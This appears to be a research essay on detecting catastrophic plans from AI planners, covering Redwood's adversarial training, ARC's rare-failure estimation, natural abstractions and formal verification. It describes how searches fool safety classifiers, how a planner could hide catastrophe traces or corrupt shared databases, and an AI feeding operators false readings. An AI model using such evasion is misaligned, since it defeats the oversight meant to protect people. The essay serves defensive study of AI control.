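Christiano gives the example of failures that get harder to find, so that the $N$th one takes $2^N$ seconds. The adversary finds 16 in the first day, 24 by the end of the first year and 31 within a century. A complex world could still produce failures that the adversary never reached, even though after a year the discoveries come about six months apart and the designers might reasonably think they were almost finished.

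Protection against one kind of search also generally transfers weakly to another (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Most research on image classifiers makes defense easier by allowing the attacker only small changes to a known image, whereas a planner can submit any plan it can describe.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, the research organisation Redwood Research tried to reach very high reliability without such a restriction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write the next one. A classifier checked whether the new sentence introduced a physical injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one passed. The researchers defined a "catastrophe" as an injury that the classifier let through.

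The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then collected failures in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand, with the classifier's score visible as they typed.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted.
- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

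People then labelled the candidates, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

They also made the classifier very strict, rejecting any sentence scoring above roughly 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose the lowest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories, which they measured by how often people preferred a filtered sentence to an unfiltered one, with 50% meaning no loss.

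| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original snippets | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| + handwritten failures | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| + tool-assisted failures | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The strict threshold had little effect on story quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways. A planner with only a few good plans to choose from would probably lose more if its detector rejected a quarter of the harmless plans.

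Adversarial training made no measurable difference on these ordinary snippets. However, the test was very unlikely to detect one, because two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

The training made the classifier harder to fool deliberately, but it was still far from infallible. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Passages that fooled the last classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training had apparently not replaced old weaknesses with new ones.

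The miss rate on random snippets also differs from the failure rate of the whole system, which draws a new sentence after every rejection. Suppose a classifier misses 1 injury in 1,000 and passes three quarters of harmless sentences. If 2.4% of the sentences drawn are injurious, about 1 in 30,000 accepted sentences contains an injury. In a battle scene where 95% are injurious, about 1 in 40 does. Repeated draws give the classifier more chances to make a mistake, even without a search for its mistakes.

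### What the researchers said later

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an August 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He thought the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and left much of the space unexplored.

Redwood's researchers later said the tone of their original announcement had been too positive. In follow-up work, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.001, low enough to pass. The classifier had also learned little from the failures it was trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it rated more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted passages safe, although most contained injuries.

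The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted failures, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. The contractors were also trying to push the score as low as possible, so most of their passages were borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to an earlier injury. These passages gave the classifier little training on blatant cases.

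They therefore didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work. A larger classifier, more frequent updates and training on the worst failures might have done better. Ziegler also recommended leaving a safety margin by defining the real catastrophe narrowly and training the detector to reject a wider set of cases around it. For planners, the experiment is mainly evidence that a detector with a very low miss rate on ordinary cases can still make blatant mistakes that a determined search finds in under an hour.

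### Estimating failures that no one has found

Adversarial training can remove only the failures that someone finds. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, works on a different approach: estimate how often a model would fail by analysing its internal calculations, then train the model to lower the estimate. The quantity of interest is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(x, M(x)) = 1\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ is the model and $C$ is a test for the failure. For a detector, $x$ is a plan, and $C = 1$ when the detector passes a plan that is catastrophic.

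This needs a trustworthy test for catastrophe, $C$. The test is only needed in training, so it can be much slower than the detector, and the designers may have such a test even if they lack a reliable detector. For example, a trusted model that takes an hour over each plan could be used as $C$, though its mistakes would carry over into the estimate.

Random sampling is no use for very rare failures. If a detector fails on one plan in a billion, or one in a trillion, a sample of 65,000 plans will almost certainly contain no failures. Wu and Hilton, at ARC, compared two kinds of alternative to random sampling.

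**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the failure more common than under the original distribution $p$, then weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$. If every failing input is a million times more common under $q$, each one counts as a millionth of a failure. The method still has to find failures, so it tends to work poorly in the same cases as adversarial training.

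**Activation extrapolation** estimates how often a model fails without needing an example of a failure. The main version records the model's internal state on many inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a failure requires an unusual value of both parts, and each occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The sample will contain several of each but probably no input with both, and the method estimates the failure rate at about 1 in 100 million. This estimate is right if the parts are independent, but too low if the unusual values tend to occur together.

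Wu and Hilton tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of input, they selected 256 tokens that the model would output with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, whose main version clearly beat random sampling.

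They give a theoretical case in which the order would reverse. SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. No one can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but anyone who treats the output as random can estimate that a random input has about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of giving it. Extrapolation would also offer a new way to train, whereas training to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

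Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same small models again. They pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which no one would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for those same outputs.

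Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages, just as you could estimate a one-in-a-billion chance as nine successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. When they penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation did better. Someone checking a catastrophe detector would probably prefer activation extrapolation, because an underestimate can lead to a catastrophe, which is worse than the unnecessary work caused by an overestimate.

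All of this concerns the probability that a small model outputs one particular token. No one has yet shown that such methods work on a detector that judges long plans.

### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how ARC's researchers have since moved to theoretical work on simpler systems, small networks with random weights. They proposed the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an estimator that analyses a system's workings can do at least as well as random sampling, on average over random systems of a given kind.

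The estimator must never extrapolate from checked behaviour to unchecked behaviour. An overview by a researcher at ARC gives an example in which someone picks 100 random numbers below $2^{30}$ and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would give an estimate of 60% for all such numbers. ARC's kind of estimator starts from a presumption of one half, and each number checked counts as no evidence about the others, so the estimate rises only to about 50.000001%. The method is designed to be this cautious because a model might behave well only when someone tests it.

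The programme has working results for random networks. ARC's algorithm tracks how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer and estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling. Parulekar and Liu note that such algorithms can also outperform sampling on rare events. ARC has launched a public contest to improve them.

Trained networks are harder than random ones because training adds structure. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and has spent very little time on real-world data. Cryptography raises another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, access to them wouldn't help, so ARC hopes to record the structure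 as training creates it.

In the summer of 2026, ARC's incoming executive director gave the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The main doubt in *Returning to ARC* is whether explaining a network's behaviour is much harder than training the network. The director thinks it probably is, but still considers the programme the best single backup if other methods fail.

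Even a perfect estimator would leave the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. As in the million-plan example, a detector can rarely fail on random plans and still fail on most of those the planner picks, so the estimate has to cover the plans that the planner will return. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution broad enough to include anything the model might meet. If this distribution makes every plan at least $1/W$ times as likely as the planner does, then

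$$\Pr_{\text{planner}}[\text{failure}] \le W \cdot \Pr_{\mathcal{D}}[\text{failure}].$$

If $W$ is a billion, guaranteeing at most one failure in a million requires an estimated failure rate of at most one in $10^{15}$. Another proposal trains an adversary to look for distributions on which the estimated failure rate is high, then adjusts the model to lower that rate. The adversary only has to find the right kind of situation, not an actual failure.

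### Who searches better

Defenders have to remove every missed catastrophe that the planner might choose, because a single one can be enough to cause a catastrophic choice. The remaining risk depends on which ones are left. In the million-plan example, removing 99 of the 100 missed catastrophes at random cuts the chance of a catastrophic choice from 92% to just under 4%. But if the highest-scoring one is left, the chance stays at 92%, because the planner's choice was always between that plan and the best safe plan.

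So defenders should run the planner against the detector in simulation, because that searches the same kinds of plans the planner will search in use. They can then train the detector on every catastrophe it missed that the planner prefers to a safe plan. Someone still has to recognise these plans as catastrophic, as Redwood's researchers found when they tried automated attacks. A program could lower the classifier's score by changing words, but only a person could tell whether the passage still described an injury.

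The planner may also improve after the test. If the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, a planner that searches 1,000 times as fast as the defenders did will find about ten more in the same time. A planner can also learn new facts about chemistry or software that open up plans no earlier adversary could have described. The defenders therefore have to repeat the search after each upgrade.

In the AXRP interview, Ziegler argued that an adversary that starts from the same model as the detector, with no extra data, shouldn't be able to fool it reliably, because training could have used the same knowledge to correct the detector. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that an adversary might gain from insight into the detector's inner workings, or from an improvement that ordinary training can't reach in small steps. Ziegler agreed this was possible but doubted it would happen often. If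 he is right, designers should give the detector at least as much knowledge as the planner has and upgrade the two together.

Defenders also have advantages. They can search for months before the planner runs, and they can give their adversary access to the detector's internals while denying it to the planner. In latent adversarial training, for example, the adversary changes the detector's internal state directly instead of searching for an input that would cause the same change. According to Wu and Hilton, this can work even when the search over inputs is hard. But an adversary with too much control can make any detector fail, including in ways that no real plan could bring about, so defenders have to limit what it may change.

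Redwood's researchers were also optimistic because the catastrophes that worry them most, such as an AI hacking its own data centre and feeding false readings to the operators, take a great deal of skill, and a system capable of that should find it easy not to do it. This is a reasonable hope for training the planner, but it helps a separate detector less, because the detector has to recognise the skilled plan.

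Christiano warns that if designers repeatedly inspect a model's internals and train away each failure they understand, they may end up with only the failures they can't understand. Unless they are very confident in their methods, he thinks they should treat even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

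## Are the worst outcomes easier to recognise than other outcomes?

The worst catastrophes are arguably also the most conspicuous once they happen. A plan that kills a billion people changes hospital records, food prices, electricity demand and the view of cities from orbit at night, while one that makes a single city slightly less pleasant may leave hardly any measurable sign. Designers would have fewer mistakes to find and remove if the worst catastrophes were as conspicuous to a catastrophe detector, but the detector evaluates a forecast, which can omit a catastrophe that would be obvious afterwards.

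### Why different learners might share concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It combines three claims:

- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
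- Many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, for example, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. Anyone trying to predict what the gearbox will do will therefore end up tracking that angle, however their mind works.

Wentworth's explanation is that information about the other details is usually lost along the way. When balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, even a tiny uncertainty about their starting positions soon grows until no ball's position can be predicted. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay predictable, and these are the quantities in the ideal gas law.

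If the hypothesis is true, a planner's world model probably contains something close to the human concepts "person" and "dead", and a detector could use them. The detector would still need a rule for which deaths count as a catastrophe, because the hypothesis is about the things people care about and doesn't by itself determine how much they care.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one learner's concept must also be available to another. A latent is a variable in a model that explains the observations but isn't observed directly. Temperature is a simple example. Consider several chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium that are far apart from each other. Let $X_i$ be the position and velocity of every molecule in chunk $i$, and let $\Lambda$ be the temperature. Temperature is a natural latent because it meets two conditions.

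**Mediation** means that the chunks are independent once the temperature is known:

$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_i P[X_i \mid \Lambda].$$

Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by studying another.

**Redundancy** means that the temperature $\Lambda$ can be determined from any single chunk $X_i$, so $\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$ for each $i$. In practice this holds only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell require the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, which measures the uncertainty about the temperature that remains once the chunk is known, to be at most some small $\varepsilon$.

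Their main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. With two chunks of gas, for example, each chunk reveals the temperature, so they share that information. A mediating latent has to account for everything the chunks share, so it must contain the temperature. Even if a second learner described the gas in completely different terms, we could still calculate the temperature from its description.

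Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among mediating latents only natural ones have this guarantee. The second learner could use all of $X_1$ as its latent, since $X_1$ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with $X_2$. A latent guaranteed to translate must therefore be recoverable from $X_1$ alone and, by the same reasoning, from $X_2$ alone.

### The argument from redundant traces

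If hospital records, food prices and satellite images each reveal mass death, any model that fully accounts for what those observations have in common must also contain that information. This holds even though "mass death has happened" isn't quite a natural latent. It fails the mediation condition because two cities' records would share further information, such as whether the cause was a war or a virus, but the theorem requires only the other learner's latent to meet that condition. An abstraction should therefore be less likely to lose a catastrophe that leaves many traces than a fact that shows up in one place.

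Redundancy also gives the detector several chances to catch a catastrophe. If it overlooks each of $k$ traces with probability $q$, and these failures are independent, it misses the catastrophe with probability $q^k$. With five traces and a 10% chance of overlooking each, this probability is 1 in 100,000.

A crude test may then be enough. *Safety First*, a collection of arguments for treating safety as a separate problem from getting everything people want, gives the example of protecting someone's hearing, which requires a limit of 80 decibels but no understanding of music. A reader adds that a manual on how not to kill the orangutans in a zoo would probably take a few hundred pages at most, and that much of it would apply to humans. The same reader estimates that a full account of what makes humans happy takes up about half the subjects in a library.

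The theorem has demanding assumptions, though. Both learners must make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide them into parts. The second learner's latent must also explain everything the parts share, which a trained network's summary may not do. In the maze experiment, the camera images showed the block, but the planner's summary did not preserve the block's position.

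The evidence for the hypothesis itself is encouraging but indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They also note that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, formalises several of his proofs but criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

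### Defining harm by violated boundaries

David Dalrymple (davidad), first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed using a natural abstraction to specify catastrophes. His early draft *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) puts forward the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". It holds that people can find a set of understandable features of the world's future such that keeping them all near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely and is feasible with available technology. He has since called the draft largely outdated, but has continued to argue for specifying the absence of catastrophe before attempting anything more ambitious.

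His favoured candidate for such a feature is a boundary violation. The mathematician Andrew Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a computer firewall and a national border. The usual formal version is a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside independent of the outside. This is the same mediation condition as before, with the skin as the mediator instead of the temperature.

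A detector would look for influences that break through the boundaries of living people, such as violence and pandemics. It would miss cancer, which develops inside the boundary, but davidad accepts this because he wants to prevent catastrophes rather than all suffering. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he also agrees that clean air and water would probably need separate rules.

Some harmless acts cross boundaries. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin, so davidad would like the theory to include consent, although he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. A reader asks how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski, another alignment researcher, wanted a mathematical definition of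 "trying not to violate another agent's boundary" and knew of no framework that supplied one. He has since changed his mind about at least part of his criticism.

These are hard cases for a theory of harm, but a detector for mass death doesn't need to get most of them right. It would be more serious if a boundary test missed a way of killing everyone, and a reader's comment on the boundaries compilation describes one. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines, so people starve. The AI has not crossed any physical boundary, such as someone's skin or a fence. The compiler replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a violation. That may be right ethically, but the detector would then have to recognise promises as well as physical separations, and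 it would still miss an AI that had promised nothing.

### Slow and disguised harms

A detector that looked for mass death directly would catch the starvation only if the forecast ran far enough. Suppose people take 30 years to lose the necessary skills and the planner's model predicts 10 years ahead. The forecast then ends in a period of unusual prosperity. But a longer forecast gives small prediction errors more steps over which to accumulate. In the theorem on exploitable world models, making the model a hundred times more accurate extended the usable forecast only about tenfold.

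The traces of a slow harm also resemble ordinary change. People have stopped practising many skills because machines took over the work, and most of those losses were harmless. A slow harm can build up without any single year's records looking alarming.

Manipulation is even harder to recognise, because it can affect the people who would report it. A reader of davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) raises the case of AI-generated propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane. The people affected might report that they were thinking more clearly than ever. To detect the propaganda, someone would have to specify when an argument persuades people of something wrong, which seems to require a theory of human values or of good reasoning.

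davidad's answer is to avoid judging the arguments at all. He would penalise plans in proportion to how far they push the world from the course it would have taken without powerful AI, and would have the world model treat people's reactions as highly uncertain. A plan to influence people could then go wrong in so many ways that leaving them alone would be the best way to keep the penalty low. The reader asks how to measure that push, since any useful action has side effects that spread through the future. It is a fair question. A strict measure would forbid most useful plans, and a loose one would leave room for a campaign that moves opinion slowly.

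davidad doesn't claim that a partial definition would last indefinitely. *Safety First* quotes an account of his plan in which he hopes to find rules that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until people had something better, and which warns that relying on them for decades could be risky.

### Typical cases and selected cases

The two conditions for a natural latent describe a probability distribution, so they can hold extremely well on average and fail completely in a few cases. Suppose the latent is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and one part of the world reveals the answer in 999 situations out of 1,000 but gives no information about it in the other. The average uncertainty is then only 0.001 bits, which looks like almost perfect redundancy. But if a search ends up in that one situation, the uncertainty is a full bit, the same as for a coin toss.

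An example from Wentworth and Lorell shows where such exceptions tend to be. Someone flips a coin that may be biased 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. If the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the two batches disagree just under 2% of the time, so "this coin favours heads" is a fairly stable concept. But for an exactly fair coin, the batches disagree about half the time. Anyone who searched for coins on which the batches disagreed would collect nearly fair ones.

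A planner that searches for high-scoring plans that the detector passes may find plans that are borderline cases of catastrophe, which would be an instance of extremal Goodhart. Evidence that babies and neural networks share concepts doesn't address this problem, because it comes from ordinary examples of things like chairs, dogs and bicycles.

The same disagreement appears in a 2026 dialogue between Gabriel Alfour and davidad. By then davidad had come to believe that, at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best language models had learned a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He relies heavily on his own long conversations with the models, though he concedes that the models often deceive their users and that he wouldn't trust them with critical tasks unless they had to use formal verification tools. Alfour replies that no one has found such an abstraction, and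 that human morals work only close to regular experience and "fail massively" outside it. He would give more weight to a test that put models in many real moral situations and recorded whether they acted well.

People disagree about Alfour's examples of abortion, eugenics and the concentration of power, even in familiar cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a billion deaths would be a catastrophe, so his argument is weaker against a catastrophe detector than against a model of goodness in general. His point about regular experience still applies, because a planner that compares millions of plans will often prefer one that nobody has tried.

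### Recognising a catastrophe and predicting one

After a catastrophe, traces such as hospital records and satellite images are separate evidence, because a fault in one doesn't affect the other. In a forecast, the same world model produces all the traces. If it wrongly predicts that an engineered virus will die out, it will also predict normal hospital records, food prices and lights at night, so every trace the detector reads will reflect the same mistake.

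Let $r$ be the probability that the world model fails to predict a catastrophe that the plan would cause. In that case every trace is missing from the forecast, and the overall chance of a miss is

$$r + (1-r)\,q^k.$$

With $r$ at 2%, $q$ at 10% and five traces, the result is about 2.001%. Fifty traces would bring it down to 2%, and adding more would not lower it further. The planner's search makes this worse because it favours high-scoring plans, which may include many whose harm the model has missed.

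The theorem about natural latents assumes that both learners make the same predictions, so it gives no guarantee about plans that exploit an error in the planner's model. An accurate model would predict different outcomes for those plans.

An outcome can be easy to recognise even when the plan that leads to it is not. A world with a billion dead is nothing like an ordinary one, but the plans that lead to the two worlds can be nearly identical. A deadly virus and a harmless one, for example, may differ by only a few letters of genetic code. The detector could have a very clear concept of mass death and still depend entirely on the model to predict which virus causes it.

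### What hiding a catastrophe costs the planner

If the world model predicts the harm, the planner has to find a plan that keeps the traces out of the forecast or makes them look harmless. Redundancy makes this very unlikely by accident but is a much weaker defence against a directed search. If the planner has access to the risk score and the score falls with each missing trace, it can remove the traces one at a time, as with the catastrophic plan that needed 20 features to pass.

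The better reply is that hiding traces takes time and resources, which lowers the plan's score. In the million-plan example, catastrophic plans had an average advantage of 3 points, and the best passing plan was a missed catastrophe 92% of the time. If a catastrophic plan must hide every trace to pass, and hiding each one lowers its score by 0.1 points, then with 10 traces the average advantage falls to 2 points, and the chance that the best passing plan is a missed catastrophe falls to just under 25%. With 20 traces, the advantage falls to 1 point and the chance to about 0.9%.

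Checking for many traces of a catastrophe works best when the planner has to hide each one separately, but a single action can sometimes hide them all. For example, the planner could corrupt the database that every report draws on, or spread the harm over so many years that each report looks normal. And if the world model doesn't predict the harm, the planner has nothing to hide, so the check doesn't discourage the plan.

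A wide margin between ordinary and catastrophic outcomes helps in a similar way. About 60 million people die in a typical year. A detector could reject any plan whose forecast shows more than 120 million deaths in a year. Almost no acceptable plan would cause that many. A plan that kills a billion people in a year would pass only if the forecast understated the deaths more than eightfold. Even a 50% error wouldn't be enough, so disputes about borderline cases stop mattering.

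The drawback is that the detector would pass a plan that killed an extra 50 million people. The margin also makes the detector unlikely to fail only when the model gets the toll slightly wrong. A model that misses the cause of the deaths altogether can be wrong by the whole billion. Limiting one cause of a harm doesn't prevent the same harm from other causes. The 80-decibel rule leaves a wide margin for noise, but a planner could still damage someone's hearing with certain antibiotics.

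### An experiment that would separate the two views

Wentworth originally proposed simulating physical systems in detail, checking whether a small summary captures their effects at a distance, comparing the summaries with human concepts, and seeing whether trained systems learn them. He hoped this would lead to an "abstraction thermometer" that could identify the concepts in any environment. Such tests would show whether concepts are shared in the situations the simulation usually produces. To find out whether a detector can rely on those concepts, researchers would also have to let a planner search for exceptions.

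One experiment could use a simulated chemical plant with two kinds of disaster. An explosion would disturb dozens of readings, and a slow leak of poison would disturb one. Researchers would train a detector until it missed both at the same low rate on random plans. They would then let a planner search 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 plans, and run the plans it chose in the simulator. If the argument from redundant traces is right, missed explosions should stay rare as the search grows, while missed leaks become common. If both become more common at the same rate, the extra traces aren't protecting the detector.

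Researchers could also show the detector what happened after each miss. If it then recognised the disaster, the error was in the forecast. If it still rated the outcome safe, the search had found a disaster that the detector's concept of catastrophe did not cover.

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing parts of the hopeful argument. In Tian and colleagues' tests, a picture of the room clearly showed that an agent had ended on the wrong side of a wall, although the forecast had it reaching the goal. In Kim and colleagues' tests, rice spills were also easier to recognise than to predict, but largely because the model lacked information about the bottle. Neither experiment varied the number of traces while increasing the search, which is the comparison the argument depends on.

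## Does a formal proof of safety close the gap?

A formal proof can rule out missed catastrophes, however hard the planner searches, if its model includes everything the real system might do. A detector that checks a single forecast can't guarantee this, because the forecast may be wrong about the plan the planner picks. A proof can cover a range of possible outcomes, but someone has to show that the range is wide enough.

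### When a proof about a model holds in the world

The proof needs an over-approximation, an abstraction that allows for at least everything the real system can do. Each abstract state $s$ stands for a set of detailed real states, written $\gamma(s)$. For example, "the car is 2 to 3 metres from the start" stands for every exact position in that range. The abstraction is sound if it meets three conditions:

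1. The real starting state $x_0$ belongs to the abstract starting state, so $x_0 \in \gamma(s_0)$.
2. If an action can take the world from $x$ to $x'$, and $x \in \gamma(s)$, then the model allows the same action to lead from $s$ to some $s'$ with $x' \in \gamma(s')$.
3. If $x$ is catastrophic and $x \in \gamma(s)$, then the formal predicate forbids $s$.

To prove a plan safe, a verifier shows that nothing the model allows under that plan leads to a forbidden state.

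Suppose a plan with such a proof did cause a catastrophe. The real events form a sequence $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n$ that ends in a catastrophic state. The first condition guarantees that $x_0$ has a matching abstract state. The second guarantees that each later state also has one, reached through moves the model allows. The third guarantees that the abstract state matching $x_n$ is forbidden. The model would then allow a route to a forbidden state, which contradicts the proof.

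This argument doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so it applies equally to a random plan and to the best of a million. In the million-plan example, a sound proof requirement would cut the number of missed catastrophes from 100 to zero, and the chance of picking one from 92% to zero. Even a planner with a complete description of the verifier couldn't find a catastrophic plan that passed, because none would exist.

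### The price in false alarms

The abstraction still loses detail, but now the predicate has to forbid any abstract state that covers both a harmless situation and a catastrophic one. If the world model records a drink only as "clear, forty per cent alcohol", the verifier must reject ethanol along with methanol. In the maze experiment, a sound filter on the planner's own summary would have had to reject the action in every pair of scenes.

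Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A model in which any action might lead to anything is sound, but no plan would pass. It is harder to find an abstraction wide enough to be sound and narrow enough for good plans to pass.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a sensor shows a car at position zero and is accurate to within 0.5 m. The car advances between 1.0 and 1.2 m per step. After $n$ steps, its position in metres lies in the range

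$$[\,n - 0.5,\;\; 1.2n + 0.5\,].$$

After three steps, the car is between 2.5 and 4.1 m from zero.

- With a wall at 4.5 m, the whole range stops short of the wall and the proof succeeds.
- With a wall at 3.5 m, part of the range lies beyond the wall and the proof fails. The car might in fact have stopped at 2.8 m, in which case the rejection is a false alarm.

The range also widens with time, from 1.6 m after three steps to 21 m after 100, which makes long plans hard to prove safe even when they are safe. New measurements narrow the range. If the sensor reads 2.7 m after three steps, the car is between 2.2 and 3.2 m, and the model rules out anything below 2.5 m. A fourth step takes the car to 4.4 m at most, so the verifier can approve that step with the wall at 4.5 m. It couldn't have approved all four steps at the start, because the range for four steps then extended to 5.3 m.

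Suppose the road is icy and the car slides 1.5 m per step. After three steps, it may reach 5.0 m. If it started at zero or further forward, it hits the wall at 4.5 m. The proof contains no error, since its conclusion still follows from its assumptions. But the car has moved in a way that the model doesn't allow, which breaks the second condition.

The designers could widen the model to allow steps of up to 1.5 m. The verifier would then reject the three-step plan on dry roads too. For the verifier to approve the plan on dry roads but not on ice, the designers would have to add ice, an ice sensor and the sensor's errors to the model.

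A planner can find gaps like this the same way it finds a detector's mistakes. If 100 of its plans are safe in the model but catastrophic in reality, and they have the same scoring advantage as in the million-plan example, the chance of picking one is again 92%, but the chosen plan now has a valid proof that it is safe in the model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that trained in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts a safe trip, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use that route. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track where the model has enough data and mark routes like this one as uncertified. That would help, provided the system can detect that the route is unfamiliar.

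### Valid proofs and failed systems

Failures of this kind have happened in ordinary software. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding half the list and repeating. A well-known programming textbook presented the method with a proof of correctness. In 2006, a developer reported that the version in Java's standard library had contained a bug for about nine years. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. In lists of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest integer the program could store and become negative. The proof didn't rule out this bug because it treated integers as unlimited in size.

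Researchers had formally proved that the exchange of messages in which two Wi-Fi devices agree on an encryption key keeps that key secret. In 2017, other researchers showed that an attacker could replay one of the messages and make a device install the same key again. This reset counters that the encryption relies on, so the attacker could decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The theorem remained true, but it didn't include a requirement about when a device should install a key.

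Attackers can also exploit hardware behaviour that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one type of attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software usually assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it.

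A specification that is too weak is especially risky when something searches for ways to satisfy it. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof that it does is very short. An AI system that looks for the easiest program to prove correct could well return this program.

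### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

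The AI's outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them. The AI can write its own proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a suitable checker would take a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to inspect. A correct proof checker has an advantage over learned judges because it rejects an invalid step however competent the rest of the proof looks.

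The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate those effects. Where over-approximation isn't feasible, the model's errors can be missed catastrophes rather than false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through trained simulators that no one can interpret, to models that people have fully audited and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee, through improvised tests, to proofs short enough for a person to read. The computer agent of Chen and colleagues would rank near the bottom of these scales, since it relies on a language model to predict the effects of its actions and interpret its written safety policies.

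A model with complete knowledge of physics would still need biological data to judge some plans. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws alone.

People are hard to predict too. The framework deals with this through nondeterminism, which means listing the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A pedestrian might wait at the kerb or step into the road, and a plan passes only if it is safe in both cases. Designers can do the same with world models, by keeping several that fit the evidence and requiring the plan to be safe in each. This protects against an error in one model, but not against an error they all share. If none of them includes ice, the three-step plan will pass in all of them.

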